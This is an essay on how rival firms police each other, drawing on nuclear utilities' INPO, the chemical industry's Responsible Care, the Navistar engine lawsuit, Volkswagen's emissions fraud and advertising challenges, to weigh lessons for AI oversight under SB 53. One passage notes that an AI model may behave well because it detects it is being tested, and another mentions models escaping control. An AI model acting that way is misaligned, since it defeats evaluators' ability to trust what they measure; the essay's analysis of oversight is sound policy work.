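In 2012 several truck makers persuaded an American court to strike down a rule that let a competitor sell engines that polluted more than the legal limit. Volvo, one of the winners, wanted "a level playing field", according to Equipment World's *Court rejects EPA’s Navistar engine exemption*. Supporters of SB 53 used almost the same words 13 years later. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies have tried gentler ways of policing each other, with very different results.

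### Nuclear utilities that inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Another bad accident at any plant could have ruined every American utility that owned a reactor, so in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check each other's safety. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is a history of INPO based on well over 100 interviews.

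In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy the nuclear industry's inspection system, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took up to two more weeks to finish the report. On site, they watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and examined how managers responded to problems.

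INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1 and most of the others a 2. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. StoneTurn (2011), in a review of nuclear safety that draws on Rees, calls this "management by embarrassment".

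A bad grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also cost a utility money. The utilities' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged top-rated sites less. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could go further than INPO. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping during their shifts. INPO held meetings, sent letters and inspected again, but the owner's response didn't satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had been criticizing the plant for more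 than two years before the shutdown, so peer pressure alone seems unlikely to have been enough.

The industry's record improved a great deal over INPO's first 30 years. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the National Commission gave INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had recently put the plant in its top category, according to StoneTurn, and INPO's inspections hadn't prevented the damage either.

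INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public can't easily judge its work. It argues that plant staff speak more freely in private, and it fought the campaigner Ralph Nader over this secrecy for nine years before winning in 1993. In a 1985 report, the industry's own leaders recommended that INPO name the best and worst plants, and the utilities accepted everything in the report except that. StoneTurn thought publication would make INPO more powerful, which seems right for a plant whose managers can live with their peers' disapproval. AI developers that let in outside evaluators face a similar choice between candour and publicity.

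Two features of the nuclear power industry made cooperation easier than it would be in AI. Utilities mostly had their own territories, so a company that lent its best engineers to a neighbour didn't lose customers to it. Safety also partly paid for itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who put the cost of even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. An AI developer that skips a test may lose nothing, and it releases its model sooner.

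INPO may soon learn how well its methods work with more competitive companies. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer government inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was strong.

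### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans blamed chemical companies in general. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to follow a code called Responsible Care. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution. Each year the company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

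King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their companies had joined, so the researchers could compare members with non-members.

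They built their measure in two steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counts as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this was dirtier than its peers, and one that emitted less was cleaner.

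Members were dirtier than non-members in the same line of business and improved more slowly relative to their peers. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the cuts came faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the code.

A programme without penalties can easily attract poor performers. Suppose neighbours and customers can't tell a clean plant from a dirty one but trust the programme's name. A clean company gains a little by joining, but a dirty one gains more because membership makes it look clean, and it needn't spend much on pollution control if nobody checks. Economists call it adverse selection when the wrong companies join, and moral hazard when companies stop trying once they are in.

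The evidence for moral hazard is suggestive at best. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That version of the test relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. King and Lenox were less confident that the code had slowed members' improvement than that it had failed to speed it up.

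Adverse selection is also hard to establish. The first participants were already in the association when it adopted the code, so their dirtier plants don't show that the code attracted them. King and Lenox didn't find that dirty companies rushed to join later, and they found no sign that clean ones were leaving.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, found more mixed results. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by about two-thirds. Both estimates cover years before the industry required outside certification. Accidents may have fallen while pollution rose because a chemical accident makes the news and damages every company's reputation, while slightly higher emissions usually don't.

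The industry did add outside checks. By 2002, it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required outside certification of the management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That is encouraging, but King is describing his own influence, and an auditor can certify a company's procedures without showing that its pollution has fallen.

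American offshore oil companies relied on the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association with an even clearer conflict of interest. It wrote safety standards, many of which the government adopted as regulations, while lobbying against stricter rules. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already do. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on testing the cement meant to seal the well.

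### Truck makers against Navistar

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told makers of heavy diesel engines to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by 95% by 2010, to 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour of engine work. Most companies met the limit with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which treats the exhaust with a urea-based fluid. Navistar, which makes International trucks, tried to meet it without the fluid by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine. Its engines emitted about 0.5 grams, and it could sell them only by using emission credits it had saved.

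Navistar paid a consultancy to test three vehicles that used its competitors' technology. In July 2010, it announced that the vehicles ran well with the fluid tank empty or with water in it, but emitted at least ten times as much nitrogen oxide (Navistar, 2010). One truck had covered over 13,000 miles in that state. Two environmental groups joined Navistar in asking regulators to close the loophole. A year later, Navistar sued the EPA for certifying the competing engines, according to FleetOwner's *Navistar sues EPA again*.

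Navistar had an obvious motive, but California's air regulator could test its claims. In its first study, the regulator found faults in two Cummins engines. One failed to slow the truck to 5 miles per hour after the driver ignored repeated warnings, as it was supposed to. Cummins quickly fixed both engines. The regulator also found that emissions rose about fourfold without the fluid, well short of tenfold.

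A second study, the California Air Resources Board's *Field Evaluation of Heavy-Duty Diesel NOx Control Strategies* (2013), reports that staff stopped 243 trucks at weigh stations, sampled fluid from 239 of them, and found no bad fluid or tampering. Navistar had drawn attention to a real weakness, but drivers weren't exploiting it. Staff also drove a Navistar truck and two competing trucks over the same route with portable measuring equipment, and the Navistar truck emitted about 2.5 times as much nitrogen oxide as the competitors.

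By late 2011 Navistar was running out of credits. The EPA helped it in January 2012 with a rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams if they paid $1,919 for each one. The agency skipped the usual public consultation. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Mack, Volvo, Daimler, Detroit Diesel and Cummins challenged the rule.

Navistar's direct competitors won in June 2012. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit held that they could sue because the EPA's rule let Navistar make sales that competed with theirs. Federal law also required penalties for missing the standard to remove any competitive disadvantage to companies that met it. The court agreed with the competitors that the rule's only purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices", and struck it down because the EPA had no good reason to skip consultation.

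The court didn't decide whether $1,919 was a fair price for the extra pollution. The EPA issued another rule in September 2012, and the court struck it down, again for inadequate consultation, as Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013) records. Navistar had already announced in July 2012, a month after the first ruling, that it would abandon its design and switch to SCR, according to FleetOwner's *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar’s EGR engines*. The lawsuit may have hastened that decision, but Navistar was short of credits and would probably have had to switch soon anyway.

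The government brought a separate case in 2015 over engines that Navistar had finished in 2010 but sold as 2009 models, which faced a looser limit. Navistar agreed to pay a $52 million penalty over 7,749 of them, according to EPA's *Navistar Inc. to Reduce 10,000 Tons of NOx Emissions* (2021). That is about $6,700 per engine, more than three times the per-engine penalty its competitors had challenged. Navistar also had to pay to cut pollution elsewhere.

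An AI developer would find it hard to copy Mack's lawsuit. Navistar had admitted missing a numerical limit, and the law protected companies in Mack's position. Mack also sued the regulator, not Navistar. The nearest equivalent would be to sue California for unlawfully excusing a competitor from SB 53, and a court might not let the developer bring that case.

The truck makers defended a standard that they had already paid to meet. Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) applies the logic of raising rivals' costs to climate policy, where a company may accept higher costs if its competitors' costs rise more. For example, Exelon, an American electricity company that owned many nuclear reactors, left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed climate legislation. A price on carbon would have cost coal-burning competitors much more than Exelon. But a company like Exelon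 has much less reason to support rules on nuclear waste, and Kennard's argument suggests that rivals will push hardest for rules on the risks they have already dealt with.

### What Volkswagen's competitors missed

Competitors have also failed to expose a fraud that they were well equipped to find. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and in 2014 the researchers reported that one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. American regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the fraud in September 2015.

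Any large car maker could have run the same tests. Manufacturers regularly buy each other's cars and take them apart, and engineers at several companies must have wondered how Volkswagen met the American limit so cheaply. Portable equipment was available, since California's regulator had used it on the Navistar truck. But it isn't clear that any competitor knew about the software, and none publicly accused Volkswagen before the researchers did.

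Some competitors had reasons not to look closely at each other. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission did not accuse the three of plotting to cheat in emissions tests, but companies that have agreed to do no more than the law requires are unlikely to investigate whether one of them is doing less. Daimler also agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated in emissions tests of its own diesels.

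In the 1990s, the American government simultaneously accused several heavy engine makers of using settings that saved fuel on the highway but increased pollution. Rivals police each other poorly when they share the same bad practice. This is a worry for AI too, since several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause.

The West Virginia researchers who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road didn't sell cars themselves and had no emissions problems of their own to hide. Independent AI researchers can test released models in much the same way, but a model may behave well because it detects the test, as the Volkswagens did. Researchers can't always solve that problem by testing the model in everyday use.

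### A place to complain about advertising

Rivals routinely police each other's advertising through the National Advertising Division. The advertising industry set it up in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs it. A competitor pays a fee to challenge a specific claim, such as "cleans twice as well". The competitor's motive matters little, because the advertiser has to supply the evidence. The division's lawyers decide whether that evidence supports the claim and, if it doesn't, recommend changing or dropping it. The loser can appeal to a panel drawn largely from the industry.

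The division can't fine anyone. It can only threaten to refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission, which BBB National Programs says will review it for possible action. Most advertisers comply before a referral. The division has usually reported a compliance rate above 90%, and Kilpatrick's *NAD 2024 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, noted that compliance was improving.

Companies evidently find the procedure useful for getting quick decisions about their rivals' claims. The division closed more cases in 2024, both those brought by competitors and those it started itself, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Filings on its fast track, which handles simple disputes in a few weeks, nearly tripled in three years, Kilpatrick found. These increases don't show that advertising has become more honest, because a competitor will challenge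 the claims that take away its customers and leave other falsehoods alone.

To stop winners from misusing its decisions, the division also forbids companies to use them in their own advertising. In 2025 AT&T ran a campaign about T-Mobile's record before the division, and when the division objected, AT&T sued. A neutral body for AI complaints would probably need a similar rule and might have similar trouble enforcing it.

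### Which of these conditions AI has

The table compares the cases on five conditions. The entry for chemicals describes Responsible Care before it required outside certification.

| Case | Measurable standard | Access to evidence | Neutral judge | Penalty | Shared reputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Partly; inspectors also use judgement | Very good, inside the plant | NRC, behind INPO | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, shutdown | Very strong |
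| Chemicals | No; companies set their own targets | Public emissions reports | None for the code | Expulsion, never used | Strong |
| Truck engines | Yes, a legal limit | Good; anyone can test a truck | Regulators and courts | Fees, fines or loss of the right to sell | Weak |
| Volkswagen | Yes, a legal limit | Good, but competitors made no public use of it | Regulators and courts | Billions of dollars, after outsiders exposed the fraud | Strong for diesel cars |
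| Advertising | Fairly; the evidence must support the claim | Advertiser supplies it | The division, then the FTC | Changing the advertisement | Modest |
| AI, December 2026 | For documents and deadlines, but hardly for danger | Good for released models, poor for the rest | State attorneys general and courts, for some promises | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and bad publicity | Fairly strong |

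Like AI developers, chemical companies shared a reputation to some extent, but this wasn't enough to make members of Responsible Care cut pollution faster than other companies. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to protect the industry's image, and a code of conduct can sometimes do that more cheaply than new equipment.

Like Responsible Care, the safety frameworks let each company choose its own targets or thresholds. SB 53 and the Illinois audits provide some of the checking that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s. But AI still has no standard like the engine emissions limit of 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour, which means the same thing for every company and which an outsider can measure.

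Chemical plants also had to report their emissions publicly, which made it possible for King and Lenox to compare members with non-members. AI developers send some of their most informative reports to the state confidentially. A researcher who wanted to repeat the study with AI companies would have mostly press releases and very little data on how often models escape control or help criminals.

AI has no insurer that reads every developer's inspection report and charges careless developers more. It also has no equivalent of the National Advertising Division for promises that companies make outside their advertising.

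Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and argued that voluntary bodies can help make frontier AI safer by drawing on AI companies' expertise. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate for this role, but Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and that xAI doesn't belong to it.

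Thomas wants Congress to supply all three, on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every American brokerage has to join FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and can ban them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and hears appeals. An AI version could suspend a dangerous model and let competitors set common standards without breaking antitrust law.

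Under the plan, a developer accused of skipping its tests could face a board that included its closest competitors, because the AI body might have only a dozen members, each with a seat on the board. FINRA largely avoids this problem because it has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas proposes independent directors and a government agency with the final say. King and Lenox had similarly thought that penalties in the chemical industry should come from "informed outsiders", partly because companies might otherwise use penalties against each other for strategic reasons.
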